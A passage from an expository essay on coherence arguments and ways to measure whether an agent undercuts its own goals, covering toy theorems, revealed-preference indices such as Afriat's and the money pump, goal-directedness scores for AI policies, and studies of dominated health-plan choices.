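In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) answer the objection differently. They fix in advance what an agent's goals may be about, then allow any scores within that limit. Their world contains no chance, so the current state and the agent's action together determine the next state. Only the final state has value.

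Imagine a robot in a house with a kitchen, a hall and a study. Every hour until midnight it can stay where it is or go to any other room, and its goals concern only where it is at midnight. Its policy is always to stay put. We can work out which scores would make this the best policy:

- From the kitchen, the robot could reach any room, and it ends up in the kitchen. So no room can score higher than the kitchen.
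- From the hall, it could also reach any room, and it ends up in the hall. So no room can score higher than the hall.
- The same reasoning applies to the study, so all three rooms must have the same score.

If the robot values every final room equally, all policies are equally good. Otherwise, no goal about the final room makes staying put the best policy. Wentworth and Lorell stress that nobody had to offer the robot a trade or try to exploit it, so the result doesn't depend on money pumps.

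The proof of the general result works backwards from the final moment, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value available. Suppose the agent chooses A over B from one state, and B over A from another state at the same time step. If both choices are optimal, A and B have equal value, and so do the final states the policy reaches from them. If such ties link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between them.

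We can also prove it with arrows. For each state and time, we draw an arrow from the final state the policy reaches to every other final state that was reachable. An arrow from X to Y means that X must score at least as high as Y for the policy to be optimal. If we can get from any final state to any other by following arrows, they must all score the same. Otherwise, some final state X has no route to some other final state Y. We then give 0 to X and every state we can reach from it by following arrows, and 1 to all the others, including Y. No arrow leads from a 0 to a 1, so the policy is optimal for these scores.

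Suppose the robot stays put in the kitchen and the hall but leaves the study for the kitchen. The kitchen and the hall must then have equal value, but the study can have less. The robot's policy is therefore optimal for the goal of not being in the study at midnight.

We cannot use the theorem to find fault with the robot's behaviour on a single evening. If we watch it spend one night in the kitchen, we can always say that it wanted to be there. To find a fault, we need to know what it would have done had it started elsewhere. So even with the restriction on goals, Shah's point about any one history still holds, and the theorem constrains behaviour only when we compare choices made in different situations.

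### Rewards before midnight

The result also fails if the robot can earn points before midnight. Suppose the kitchen scores 5 at midnight, the hall 3 and the study 0, and there are six hours left. The robot also earns 6 points for every hour it doesn't move. If it starts in the study and stays there, it scores 36. If it moves to the kitchen once, it scores 30 for the other five hours and 5 at midnight, for a total of 35. Staying put is now the best policy from every room. In the same way, we can reward the actions any policy takes by enough to outweigh anything the agent might gain later, so every policy is optimal for some goal other than indifference.

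Wentworth and Lorell accept that any behaviour can be called coherent if the goals are chosen to fit it. They think coherence seriously constrains only agents that mostly care about things far in time from their choices. They compare this to electric fields, where suitable charges could produce any field, but only some fields are possible in a region without charges.

The theorem also leaves out uncertainty. Letting an action have several possible results is an easy way to add a little. But if the agent doesn't know which state it is in, the proof fails, because attaching values to earlier states no longer makes sense. The agent might also act just to store information for later, and a full theorem would have to derive the agent's credences as well as its goals. Falling slightly short of the best score is less of a problem. If staying put always gets the robot within 1 point of the best final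 score, the rooms' scores can differ by at most 1 point.

There is a further gap between this theorem and a proof that the robot undercuts itself. Suppose it has two goals for midnight, warmth and quiet:

| Room | Warmth | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 9 | 2 |
| Hall | 6 | 6 |
| Study | 2 | 9 |

No room dominates another, so staying put is not a mistake on any single evening, whichever room the robot starts in. The only single score that fits this policy rates all the rooms equally, but the robot hasn't lost anything that evening by following it. Over many evenings it does lose, because if it starts equally often in each room, staying put gives it an average of about 5.7 for both warmth and quiet, while always going to the hall would give it 6 for both. This mistake resembles the one Robert makes if he trades children against older patients at different rates in two hospitals.

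### Checking a table of values

An agent that plans for the distant future may keep a table of how useful each state is for achieving its final goals. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth shows how we could find errors in such a table without knowing those goals. A *cache* is a store of results that a program has already worked out. In the Fibonacci sequence, for instance, each number from the third on is the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries in a cache of the sequence are 3, 5 and 11, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell without looking at the rest.

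He then describes a game that starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and lasts ten turns. On each turn the player picks one of four moves, and a move that would go outside the range does nothing:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

Only the final number earns points, and those points can be assigned in any way. To play well, it helps to keep a table of the best final score still reachable from each number on each turn. From 23, the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of 23 on one turn must equal the highest of those four numbers' values on the next. Suppose the next turn's values are 40, 52, 38 and 70, but the table lists 90 for 23. No move leads to a number worth 90, so the table contains an error, however the points are assigned.

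Computer scientists call this condition a Bellman equation. If the whole table meets it and the last entries match the points, a player who always moves to the highest-valued number will get the best possible final score. Wentworth thinks people use something like this table and can pick up bad entries. For example, someone may come to value spreading a message because others told her it was important, even though spreading it has nothing to do with what she ultimately wants.

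Wentworth claims that an agent whose values fail the check doesn't maximise any utility function over final outcomes, which is too strong. Suppose we take a correct table and add to each entry 10 points for every turn that remains. Every check now fails by 10, but the ranking of the next four numbers never changes, so the player makes the same moves and gets the same score. A faulty table does harm only if it changes a choice, as with the ferry captain's inconsistent credences.

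For that reason the choices themselves are a better test. If an agent swaps in a circle, as the pizza diner did, and strictly prefers each thing it gets to the thing it gives up, no set of values fits its choices. If the agent may also swap between things it values equally, it must value everything in the circle equally, but it can still care about other things. Only many such circles would rule out every set of values except complete indifference.

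The faulty table also becomes correct if we can choose a reward for each move. Replying to a reader, Wentworth explains that such short-term rewards exist for any table of values. We set the reward for each move to the value of the current number minus the value of the next one. If the move from 23 to 70 itself earns 90 − 70 = 20 points, then 23 really is worth 90.

### Who decides what goals may be about?

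Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem assumes that goals depend only on the final state. Even this restriction may rule nothing out, because a state can include a record of the past, such as the memories of Ngo's traveller. Suppose the robot keeps a complete log of its evening, and we count the log as part of its final state. Then two different routes can never lead to the same final state, so every policy is optimal for some goal other than indifference. The restriction rules something out only if we ignore most of what the log contains.

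If we ignore all of it, we exclude goals that many people have. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the cache article seems to offer a choice between an agent that coherently pursues a long-term goal and something as uninteresting as a rock. His counterexample is Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity throughout. Suppose Bob is selling a car with a bad gearbox:

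| What Bob does | Price | Lies told |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the fault from a neighbour | £4,000 | 1 |
| Tells the neighbour about the fault | £3,000 | 0 |
| Tells a dealer about the fault | £2,500 | 0 |

If only Bob's final debt counts, telling the neighbour the truth wastes £1,000. If honesty also counts, telling the neighbour the truth is undominated, but going to the dealer is still a mistake. So we can allow goals about conduct without excusing everything. A goal of telling no lies applies to many of Bob's possible actions, and it gives him no reason to choose the dealer. A goal of selling this car to this dealer would serve only to excuse that choice.

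*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes treating a system as pursuing a goal only if this is the most efficient way to predict it, which would exclude such tailor-made goals. The easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is usually to ask how we would try to win from its position. But a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot just as well as a long one that models the world and works out which twitch best serves the robot's supposed goal. By this rule the robot has no goal, so it can't undercut one.

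The most efficient method of prediction depends on who is predicting. Shah replied that many people, including some of his relatives, predict their laptops most efficiently by treating them as if they had goals. The essay also gives a version that doesn't depend on the predictor's abilities. It compares the lengths of the shortest programs that predict the behaviour. The comparison depends on the programming language only up to a constant, but with a short record of behaviour that constant may be large enough to determine the result.

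A rule like this also has to allow for mistakes. If an agent's goals must fit every one of its choices, no agent with goals can be incoherent. "Alice wants fruit and doesn't look ahead" fits her three trades less exactly than "Alice wants to make these three trades", but it gives us some idea of what she will do at the next market. If we accept the first explanation, we can say that she made a mistake.

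Wentworth and Lorell hold that coherence is about revealed preferences. We can learn a lot about an agent's goals by observing more choices, but we also need some limit on which goals to take seriously, and the choices alone can't provide it. If we offer Ben a free bus ride on a day when he has no shopping to do, and he stays at home, he probably doesn't ride for pleasure, so his £3 looks wasted. But someone determined to defend him can reply that he enjoys the bus only on shopping days. However many choices we observe, the limit has to come from something else, such as what Ben tells us, what we know about people like him, or, with a machine, how its makers built it.

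Even when an AI is a tool, we should judge its coherence by its own goals rather than its owner's. Grace imagines that you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. If the AI really values red balls more on Tuesdays, it has not undercut its own goals. You still have a reason to change it, because you and the AI together could have done better, but that is a fault in the pair and doesn't make the AI incoherent.

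Even when we agree on what goals may be about, many different goals still qualify. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training penalties for language models, which are zero whenever some objective can rationalise the model's behaviour. The paper presents these penalties as an addition to other training signals, since a coherent model may have any objective that fits its behaviour. By the same standard, if Bob cares about both money and honesty, he is as coherent when he hides the fault for £4,000 as when he admits it.

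## How could an agent's coherence be measured?

Suppose Bob wants both money and an honest sale. If he sells to the dealer for £2,500 when he could have sold just as honestly to the neighbour for £3,000, his mistake costs him £500. This is easy to calculate because the two sales differ only in price. Measuring such a loss is harder for an agent that has several goals and makes many choices, and harder still if we don't know its goals.

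Suppose first that we do know them. Priya runs a village library, and she wants new books and long opening hours. This month she spends her whole budget of £1,000 on 50 books at £10 each from a shop and 25 hours of staff time at £20 an hour. She knows that a wholesaler sells the same books for £8, and she has no reason to prefer the shop. We could measure her mistake in any of these ways:

- Count her dominated choices. She chose a bookseller and a number of staff hours, and only the choice of bookseller was dominated, so the share is one half.
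- Work out how much more of both things she could have had. The wholesaler would have left her £100 to spend on extra books and extra hours.
- Work out how little she could have spent for the same results. She needed only £900, or 0.9 of her budget.

Counting is the simplest method, and it requires only that we can rank the options on each goal. But it gives an overpayment of a penny the same weight as an overpayment of £100. The result also depends on what we call a choice, since the share would be 50 out of 51 if Priya had ordered each book separately. Counting can also miss a loss altogether, as it does with Nadia's two trades, which were dominated as a pair although neither was dominated when she made it.

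The extra books and hours show the size of the loss only once we decide how to compare books with hours. With £100, Priya could have had about 3.6 more books and 3.6 more hours, an equal number of each. If we count her opening time in minutes, the equal gain is 12 books and 12 minutes. Percentages avoid this problem, because she could have had 11% more of each whatever the units. But percentages are only meaningful on a scale with a true zero, and many goals don't have one. If she rated the comfort of her reading room from 0 to 10, going from 5 to 6 would be a gain of 20%. On a scale from 10 to 20, the same improvement would be a gain of less than 7%.

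An agent's loss can also be measured by the smallest share of its budget that would have been enough to do as well on every goal. *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* (Debreu, 1951) used such a share to measure the "dead loss" of a whole economy. Its coefficient is the smallest fraction of the available resources that would leave every consumer at least as satisfied as before. This suits an economy because there is no agreed way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. If we replace the consumers with an agent's goals, we need to know only whether each goal does at least as well as before. This is the only method that shows how large a loss is without needing a common scale for the goals.

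We still need a way to shrink the resources when there are several. Suppose Priya also has 30 hours of volunteers' time and needs all of it to get the same results. If we shrink her money and her volunteers' time in the same proportion, any fraction below 1 leaves her short of volunteers. The coefficient is then 1, although she wasted £100. Strict dominance also failed to detect the waste when the father took a taxi to the school play.

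### Bread and cheese at the wrong prices

If we don't know an agent's goals, we have to look for contradictions in its choices. Suppose we have only Greta's grocery receipts for two weeks, and each week she bought more of whichever food was more expensive.

| | Cost of 1 loaf and 2 cheeses | Cost of 2 loaves and 1 cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (bread £1, cheese £2) | £5 (bought) | £4 |
| Week 2 (bread £2, cheese £1) | £4 | £5 (bought) |

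In week 1 she could have bought the bread-heavy basket and had £1 left to spend on more food. So if she likes both foods, the cheese-heavy basket must be better for her. Her purchase in week 2 implies the opposite. No utility function that increases with the amount of each food fits both receipts.

Economists call the condition she breaks the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. It rules out any cycle of purchases in which the shopper could have afforded the next basket each time, and at least once for less than she spent. By Afriat's theorem (1967), a set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function exactly when it satisfies this axiom.

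Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, use these prices and quantities to show how a trader could exploit such a shopper. In week 1 the trader sells Greta the cheese-heavy basket for £5 and buys the bread-heavy one for £4. In week 2 he sells her the bread-heavy basket for £5 and buys the cheese-heavy one for £4. He ends up with the goods he started with and £2 of her money. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) introduced the *money pump index* in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. Greta's index is that £2 divided by the £10 she spent, which is 0.2. Even without a trader, she spent £2 more than she needed to, because each basket cost £4 in the other week.

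Afriat proposed a different index. We shrink all the shopper's budgets by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. At 0.8 of its real size, each of Greta's budgets is £4, so the basket she turned down no longer costs less than her budget. Her score on *Afriat's efficiency index* is therefore 0.8, where 1 would mean no contradiction. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) calls it by far the most widely used index of its kind.

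There are several others. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* describes how Hal Varian let each budget shrink by a different amount, and how Houtman and Maks looked for the largest set of purchases that fit together. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) adds the minimum cost index of Dean and Martin, which discards whichever comparisons it can most cheaply ignore until no circle is left. Greta's two receipts give these scores:

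| Index | What it measures | Greta's score |
|---|---|---|
| Money pump | Money a trader could extract, as a share of spending | 0.2 |
| Afriat | Share of every budget at which the contradiction disappears | 0.8 |
| Varian | The same, with a separate share for each budget | 0.8 in one week, 1 in the other |
| Houtman–Maks | Largest share of purchases that fit one utility function | 0.5 |
| Minimum cost | Cost of the comparisons discarded, as a share of spending | 0.1 |

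### Why the indices disagree

An Afriat score of 0.8 means that, whatever utility function the shopper has, she could have done as well on at least one of her purchases for about 20% less. She may have wasted nothing on the rest. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues against the common reading that she wasted 20% of her money. In his example, a consumer spends $1 on each of two baskets. When she bought the first, the second would have cost 50 cents, and when she bought the second, the first would have cost 80 cents. Afriat's index is 0.8, but by switching the two purchases she could have had the same goods for $1.30 instead of $2, a saving of 35%.

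The two indices differ because Afriat's depends only on the weakest link in a circle, while the money pump index adds up all the links. The difference is large in an example from Echenique, Lee and Shum. In one version, a consumer makes three purchases, for 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. When she made the first purchase, the second basket would have cost the same, and when she made the second, so would the third. But when she paid $1 for the third basket, she could have bought the first for a cent. The money pump index for this circle is about 0.83. Afriat's index is 1, because shrinking the budgets by any amount breaks the two ties.

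Afriat's index also doesn't measure how often a shopper contradicts herself. Echenique imagines two shoppers who each have a "Jekyll" and a "Hyde" set of tastes. One follows Hyde in nine periods out of ten, and the other alternates. Both score 0.8 on Afriat's index because their worst contradictions are equally bad. On the Houtman–Maks index they score 0.9 and 0.5, but those scores would be the same even if their contradictions cost them only pennies. So anyone comparing two agents should decide beforehand whether frequent mistakes or expensive ones matter more.

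Echenique, Lee and Shum suggest averaging the money pump index over all of a shopper's contradictions, but 26 purchases can form about 4 × 10²⁵ different circles. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that the average is hard to compute for large data sets. Lanier and colleagues point out that the average can also rise when some of the contradictions disappear. They add a third purchase to receipts like Greta's and get four contradictions, from which a trader could extract 2, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. When they change the third purchase slightly, two of the contradictions disappear and the average rises to 2.

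Their alternative is the most that a trader could make from all the receipts together, which is 2 both before and after the change. A computer can find this total quickly, and it has a meaning that doesn't depend on the trader. Suppose the cheese-heavy basket is worth £a to Greta and the bread-heavy one £b. In week 1 she was left with a − 5 after paying, when she could have had b − 4. In week 2 she was left with b − 5, when she could have had a − 4. Her loss over the two weeks is at least

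(b − 4) − (a − 5) + (a − 4) − (b − 5) = 2.

The values a and b cancel, so she lost at least £2 of value however much she likes bread or cheese. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader can extract always equals the smallest loss compatible with the receipts, taken over all utility functions. That makes the total attractive for agents whose goals we don't know. But it assumes that an extra pound is always worth the same to the shopper and that she could have moved spending from one week to another. They also have a version for shoppers who can't move spending between weeks.

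### Bad records, old prices and lucky guesses

Greta's receipts could be wrong. Echenique, Lee and Shum calculate how large a money pump a consistent shopper might appear to have if prices were recorded with random errors. Suppose each recorded price of bread or cheese is typically off by 50p (the standard deviation of the error). A consistent shopper would then appear to lose £2 or more on Greta's two baskets at most 2.3% of the time. If the typical error is £1, this rises to at most 16%, and we couldn't rule out that Greta was consistent. Their method, like the previous one, assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to her in both weeks.

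Greta could also have been wrong about the prices. Suppose bread and cheese swap prices every week, and she always goes by last week's prices. In week 1 she thinks the cheese-heavy basket costs £4 and the bread-heavy one £5, and in week 2 she thinks the reverse. Each time she buys the basket she believes is cheaper. Her choices are consistent given what she believes, and her only mistake is not checking the labels. Lanier and colleagues show that with enough receipts we could recover the tastes of a shopper like this, if the prices she has in mind vary in the same way as the real ones, as old prices do in a steady market. But we can't tell from the receipts alone whether she was wrong about the prices or worked against herself.

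A good score can be equally misleading. At Greta's prices, a shopper who spends £5 a week and divides it at random between bread and cheese contradicts herself only if she spends less than a third of her money on the cheaper food in both weeks. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%, so 89% of random shoppers would pass a two-week test. Only about 25% would pass a ten-week test with alternating prices. If the prices never changed, all of them would pass, because every basket a shopper chose would cost the same £5, so she could never have turned down a cheaper one that she chose in another week. A score is hard to interpret until we know how well a random chooser would do on the same choices.

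### How many purchases can two goals excuse?

The indices so far test whether a single utility function fits a shopper's purchases, but coherence doesn't require a single utility function. In 2007, the economists Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen published tests for households whose members want different things, and the same idea works for one shopper with several goals. A purchase then counts as a mistake only if some other affordable basket Pareto-dominates it.

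This excuses Greta. Perhaps she wants food that is both tasty and filling, and finds cheese tastier and bread more filling. If the cheese-heavy basket was the tastiest she could afford in week 1, and the bread-heavy one was the most filling she could afford in week 2, neither was dominated. We can excuse any two purchases that use up the budget this way, by choosing two goals so that each purchase is the best affordable one for one of them.

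Three purchases can be enough to catch a shopper with two goals, if they are extreme. Suppose Greta buys a single item each week, and it is always the dearest:

| | Bread | Cheese | Honey | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £5 | £2 | £2 | Bread |
| Week 2 | £2 | £5 | £2 | Cheese |
| Week 3 | £2 | £2 | £5 | Honey |

In week 1 she could have had the cheese and the honey together, with £1 left over. If more of any food is better for both her goals, that basket is better on both than cheese alone or honey alone. So the bread is undominated only if it beats both cheese alone and honey alone on some goal. The same reasoning applies to the cheese and the honey, so for all three choices to be undominated, each food must rank first on some goal. Only one food can rank first on each goal, and Greta has just two goals, so she has undercut herself in at least one of the weeks, although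 we can't say which.

If she had three goals, her purchases could again be coherent. The same argument shows that any n purchases of this kind are consistent with having n goals, but n + 1 purchases can be inconsistent with them. For ten goals we would need at least eleven receipts, and to repeat this argument each purchase would have to cost more than the other ten together. Real purchases are nothing like that, so in practice we would need far more receipts. Each added goal weakens the Pareto test, so we have to collect more evidence.

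### Agents that don't go shopping

A robot or a civil servant may have no purchase records. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) explains that Afriat's index requires budgets that can shrink towards a fixed point and an agent that always wants more of each good. The Houtman–Maks index requires neither, because it only counts choices. The pizza diner with circular preferences scores 2/3, since any two of her three preferences are consistent. But the index can't show how much an agent like her loses by her mistake.

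Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from policies instead of single choices. They consider two ways to produce a policy. The first is to pick one at random, and the second is to pick a random goal, defined by a reward for each state or move, and then find a near-optimal policy for it. An agent's score is the chance of getting its policy the second way divided by the chance of getting it the first way.

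We can work this out for the robot that cares only about which room it is in at midnight, assuming it has one move left. From each of the three rooms it can end up in any of the three, so it has 27 possible policies, and a random pick has a 1/27 chance of choosing any given one. If we instead give the rooms random values, the best policy is to go to the most valuable room from wherever the robot is. There are three such policies, one for each room, and each has a 1/3 chance of being the best. The policy "always go to the kitchen" therefore scores 1/3 ÷ 1/27 = 9. Staying put scores 0, because it is never the best policy unless the rooms tie.

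Nobody can list every policy of a large AI system, so Xu and Rivera train a second program, a *classifier*, to estimate which method a policy came from. If the classifier is 80% sure that the policy came from a random goal, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In their small artificial worlds, the most useful clue was whether the policy left the agent where it was, as our robot's did. For language models, they had to replace goals with two styles of training, feedback on every word and feedback on only a few. The classifier told the two apart with some success, but this falls far short of showing that either model has goals.

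The score also depends on which goals we sample. If the random goals include rewards for individual moves, staying put can be an excellent policy. Xu and Rivera therefore also use a version that rewards only a few states or moves, which favours planning far ahead. We still have to decide what goals may be about, as discussed earlier, but their method makes that choice explicit.

### Vague goals and stated goals

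Some goals are too vague for one number, but we can often measure coherence without making them exact. Suppose the translator who wants "enough" free time takes the museum's contract, which leaves her 14 free hours a week, although the publisher would pay £100 a week more and leave her 11. She has wasted £100 a week if 11 hours or fewer would be enough, but nothing if she needs 14. We can report both results and say that the verdict changes once she needs more than 11 hours. If she tells us that enough is between 8 and 10 hours, we can conclude that she wasted the £100 without asking for an exact figure.

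A goal may also apply only in some situations. A man who wants quiet at home and company at work doesn't contradict himself by paying to avoid noise in the evening and paying to share an office in the morning, so we should measure his choices in the two places separately. But if we can keep dividing his life into new situations, nothing he does will ever count as a mistake. To prevent this, we can define the situations before we look at his choices, or define them from one month's choices and test them on the next month's.

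The simplest way to learn an agent's goals is to ask, but people are often wrong about what they want, and a language model's answer may reflect how it was trained to talk. If a woman says she wants to read more but watches television every evening, she may be undercutting her own goal. She may also want to read less strongly than she thinks, or just like the idea of being a reader. Inferring her goals from what she does instead would be circular, because we would be choosing goals to fit the behavior we want to judge.

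A free offer can help, like the free bus ride for Ben. If she keeps turning down free audiobooks on train journeys when she would otherwise stare out of the window, reading probably isn't one of her goals. If she accepts them and also pays for two subscriptions to the same audiobook library, we can tell that she is wasting money even if we don't know how much reading matters to her compared with television.

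### Could she easily have done better?

We could easily see from Greta's receipts what else she could have bought, but a real supermarket sells thousands of products, and nobody compares every affordable basket. For Alice, it seemed sensible to ask whether a similar person with similar experience could easily have done better without hindsight. To measure coherence by that standard, we have to find out what such a person would find easy.

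One way is to give many similar people the same problem and the same amount of time, and count how many find the better option. Another is to present the same options more plainly. When Rabin and Weizsäcker showed people in London the combined results of their gambles, nobody chose the dominated pair. So the better pair was easy to recognise, and the hard part was thinking to combine the gambles.

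We still have to decide what share of similar people must find an option before we call it feasible. Half and a quarter are both reasonable cut-offs, so it would be better to report the score at several cut-offs than to hide the choice in a single number. Computer programs are easier to test this way because we can run the same program a hundred times on the same problem. If 90 runs find the cheaper supplier, the other ten missed something they could have found.

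Thinking takes time and effort, and most people want to save both, but that doesn't excuse every mistake. Suppose Ben lost £3 on the bus because he saved himself ten seconds of arithmetic. That values his time at £1,080 an hour. If he also queued for 15 minutes that week to get £1 off a sandwich, he treated his time as worth no more than £4 an hour. By doing the sum and skipping the queue, he could have had £2 more and almost 15 minutes more. Counting time as a goal therefore wouldn't excuse his choices, for the same reason that wanting free days didn't excuse Nadia's.

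Ben could be defended on the grounds that he dislikes arithmetic far more than queueing. That might be true, and we can test it by checking whether he also avoids sums when he splits a bill. The effort of thinking can excuse every mistake only if we may assume a different amount of effort for each one.

Ben also can't know whether a sum is worth doing until he has done it, so we should judge his habit rather than a single trip. Suppose he values the effort of checking the fare at 20p, and one trip in ten would otherwise lose him £3. Checking every time saves him 30p a trip on average, so he is worse off if he habitually doesn't check. If only one trip in twenty would lose him £3, checking saves 15p on average and isn't worth the effort, so his £3 loss is bad luck, like Lois's supper.

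### One run, one model or the whole company

It is less obvious who is making the choices with software than with people. A company might use a language model to manage its office equipment. Each *run* of the model starts with fresh instructions and ends when the task is done. One run buys a monitor for £100 because the stock looks low, and another sells an identical monitor for £80 because the stock looks high. We may find no mistake in either run if we measure them separately, but we find a £20 loss if we measure the model across its runs, or the company.

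A process can also be coherent when one of its runs is not. One run might order the same chairs twice, and a second run that checks orders might cancel the duplicates. The first run would be wasteful, but the company would lose nothing. So we can learn little about a process by measuring one of its runs, and a company with good checks could get coherent results from a model that often undercuts its own goals.

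The right unit depends on what we want to predict. We should measure the whole company to predict how much it will lose on monitors, but compare many of the model's runs to predict how it will behave in a new job. We can pool those runs only if the model had the same goals in each. If one customer tells the model to buy whatever is cheapest and another tells it to buy whatever arrives soonest, the pooled purchases will look inconsistent even if the model did exactly what each customer wanted.

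We also have to check that the runs could have done better together. If they couldn't communicate, the run that sold a monitor had no information about what another had paid. But they could all have followed a rule never to pay more or accept less than £90, just as Nadia could have settled on a price for her free days. The company would then have had the same number of monitors and £20 more. So the model as a whole could have avoided the loss, even though no single run could have detected it.

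### A rock wastes nothing

A rock does at least as well as Priya on every measure of waste, because it never does anything and so never takes a dominated option or pays twice for a monitor. *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (tsvibt, 2022) describes two ways to look at a mind that explain why this seems wrong. Counting down means starting from a perfectly efficient agent and looking for shortfalls, such as wasted resources, missed opportunities and days spent undoing the previous day's work. Counting up means starting from a rock and looking at what the mind can do and how its abilities work together.

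Most of the indices above count down, and this can make a weak agent look better than a strong one. Suppose two gardeners have identical allotments:

| | Harvest | Most she could have managed | Share of her own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 20 kg | 20 kg | 100% |
| Expert | 90 kg | 100 kg | 90% |

The beginner did everything someone with her experience could have thought of, so she wasted nothing. The expert made a mistake that another expert would have avoided. Counting down puts the beginner ahead, although the expert grew more than four times as much food. This happens because it compares each gardener with what a similar agent could easily have done, a standard that is fair to beginners but gets stricter as an agent's skills grow. If we judge both gardeners against the expert's 100 kg, the beginner scores 20%. That score better predicts how much food she will grow, but it no longer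 shows whether she works against herself.

To count up, we would look for other signs. One is taking steps that are useless alone. tsvibt gives the example of a building crew who dig trenches, pour concrete and put up a frame, most of which pays off only because they carry on to the roof. Another sign is getting the same result in spite of obstacles. A gust of wind may snap a branch if it happens to blow in the right place, but a person who wants to break the branch can find it while hungry or half asleep, lean on it, wiggle it, and fetch a saw if that fails. We could measure this by starting an agent from many different positions and counting how often it reaches the same end. The robot that always goes to the kitchen would then do better than the one that stays put, even on evenings when both finish there.

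The two ways of counting often find the same fault. In one of tsvibt's examples, someone holding an unevenly weighted object adjusts her grip to keep it from turning, so in a sense she knows that one side is heavier. Later she pushes it towards the edge of a table, judging by its even shape, and it falls off. Counting down treats this as a failure to use knowledge she already had, while counting up treats it as an ability she hadn't yet gained, that of using what she knows by touch when she judges by eye. The second description is more useful for predicting what she will be able to do next, because it identifies the missing ability.

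Both depend on how wide a range of alternatives we consider. tsvibt points out that evolution is very good at finding single mutations that would help an animal breed, so it leaves few opportunities unused within that narrow range. But the nerve to a giraffe's larynx runs down its neck and back up. An engineer who could rewrite the whole genome would route the nerve directly, which no series of small improvements has done.

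## What have tests of people and AI systems found?

To test whether someone undercuts her own goals, we need to give her a choice in which one option is worse than another in every way she cares about. Some American employers have given their staff such choices, apparently without meaning to. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied 23,894 employees of a US firm who chose among health plans that differed only in their financial terms. A plan's *premium* is its price, which the employee pays whether or not she falls ill. Its *deductible* is the amount she must spend on medical bills before the insurance starts to pay.

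At this firm, nearly every plan with a low deductible cost so much extra that an otherwise identical plan with a higher deductible beat it. Some invented figures show how this can happen, if we assume that the insurance pays everything above the deductible:

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with a $500 deductible and a $1,700 premium | Total cost with a $1,000 deductible and a $1,000 premium |
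|---|---|---|
| None | $1,700 | $1,000 |
| $750 | $2,200 | $1,750 |
| $5,000 | $2,200 | $2,000 |

The second plan costs less no matter how ill the employee gets. Most of the firm's employees chose a plan that was worse than another on offer, and their extra spending equaled 24% of the premiums on the plans they chose. Low-income employees did this more often, and most people didn't switch to a better plan the next year.

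This is a direct test of dominance as long as the plans differ only in money. An employee with no savings might still want a low deductible, because a $1,000 bill in January is harder to pay than a larger premium spread over the year. Bhargava and his co-authors tested such explanations with hypothetical choices. They concluded that the main cause was a mistaken belief about which plans were better value, not an informed dislike of deductibles. Greta made a similar mistake when she shopped using last week's prices, but these employees could have corrected theirs with a little arithmetic.

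Other firms offer similar menus. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, compared high- and low-deductible plans across many firms. They estimate that the high-deductible plan was financially better over a wide range of medical needs at roughly half of the firms, and that choosing it typically saved more than $500 a year in expectation. They suggest that these menus arise because employers pass on the difference in average cost between the two plans' members. These figures describe the plans firms offer and don't measure how many employees choose badly.

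### Consistent choices that waste money

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), a much-cited study of ordinary households, instead tested whether some utility function could explain all of a person's choices. The sample was 1,182 Dutch households, according to *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post about an early version of the study. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one. For each decision, a computer drew a budget line at random, which set how many points in one account the participant had to give up for a point in the other. One of the two accounts, picked with equal chances, then determined the payment.

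Consistency scores varied a lot. Choi and colleagues report that people with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were men and younger people. A household whose score was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth, and this link remained when they allowed for several other differences between households. Consistent people may manage their money better, but wealth might also make it easier to choose carefully, or something the researchers didn't measure could affect both.

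A perfect consistency score doesn't rule out waste. Suppose a participant puts everything into red in every round, including one where the budget line runs from 100 blue points to 50 red points. A utility function that counts only red points fits all her choices, so they are consistent. But in that round she has an even chance of 50 points or nothing, when she could have had an even chance of 100 points or nothing. Unless she cares about the colour of the account, she has given up half of the possible prize. That choice is stochastically dominated, so a consistency score doesn't measure the share of choices that a person got right.

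The experiments on narrow bracketing do test dominance. Together with the findings on health plans, they show that people often fail to choose an option that is better by their own standards, at least when finding it requires some arithmetic.

### Does one score fit a machine's choices?

Researchers who test AI systems have mostly followed the second approach and looked for a utility function that fits. In the simplest case, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 neural network agents to move through small mazes towards a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Some learned to seek one object, and others to seek one and then a second.

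Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that the agents had never encountered, and ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs. The agents had not been taught in training how to choose between objects such as a black diamond and a green ring.

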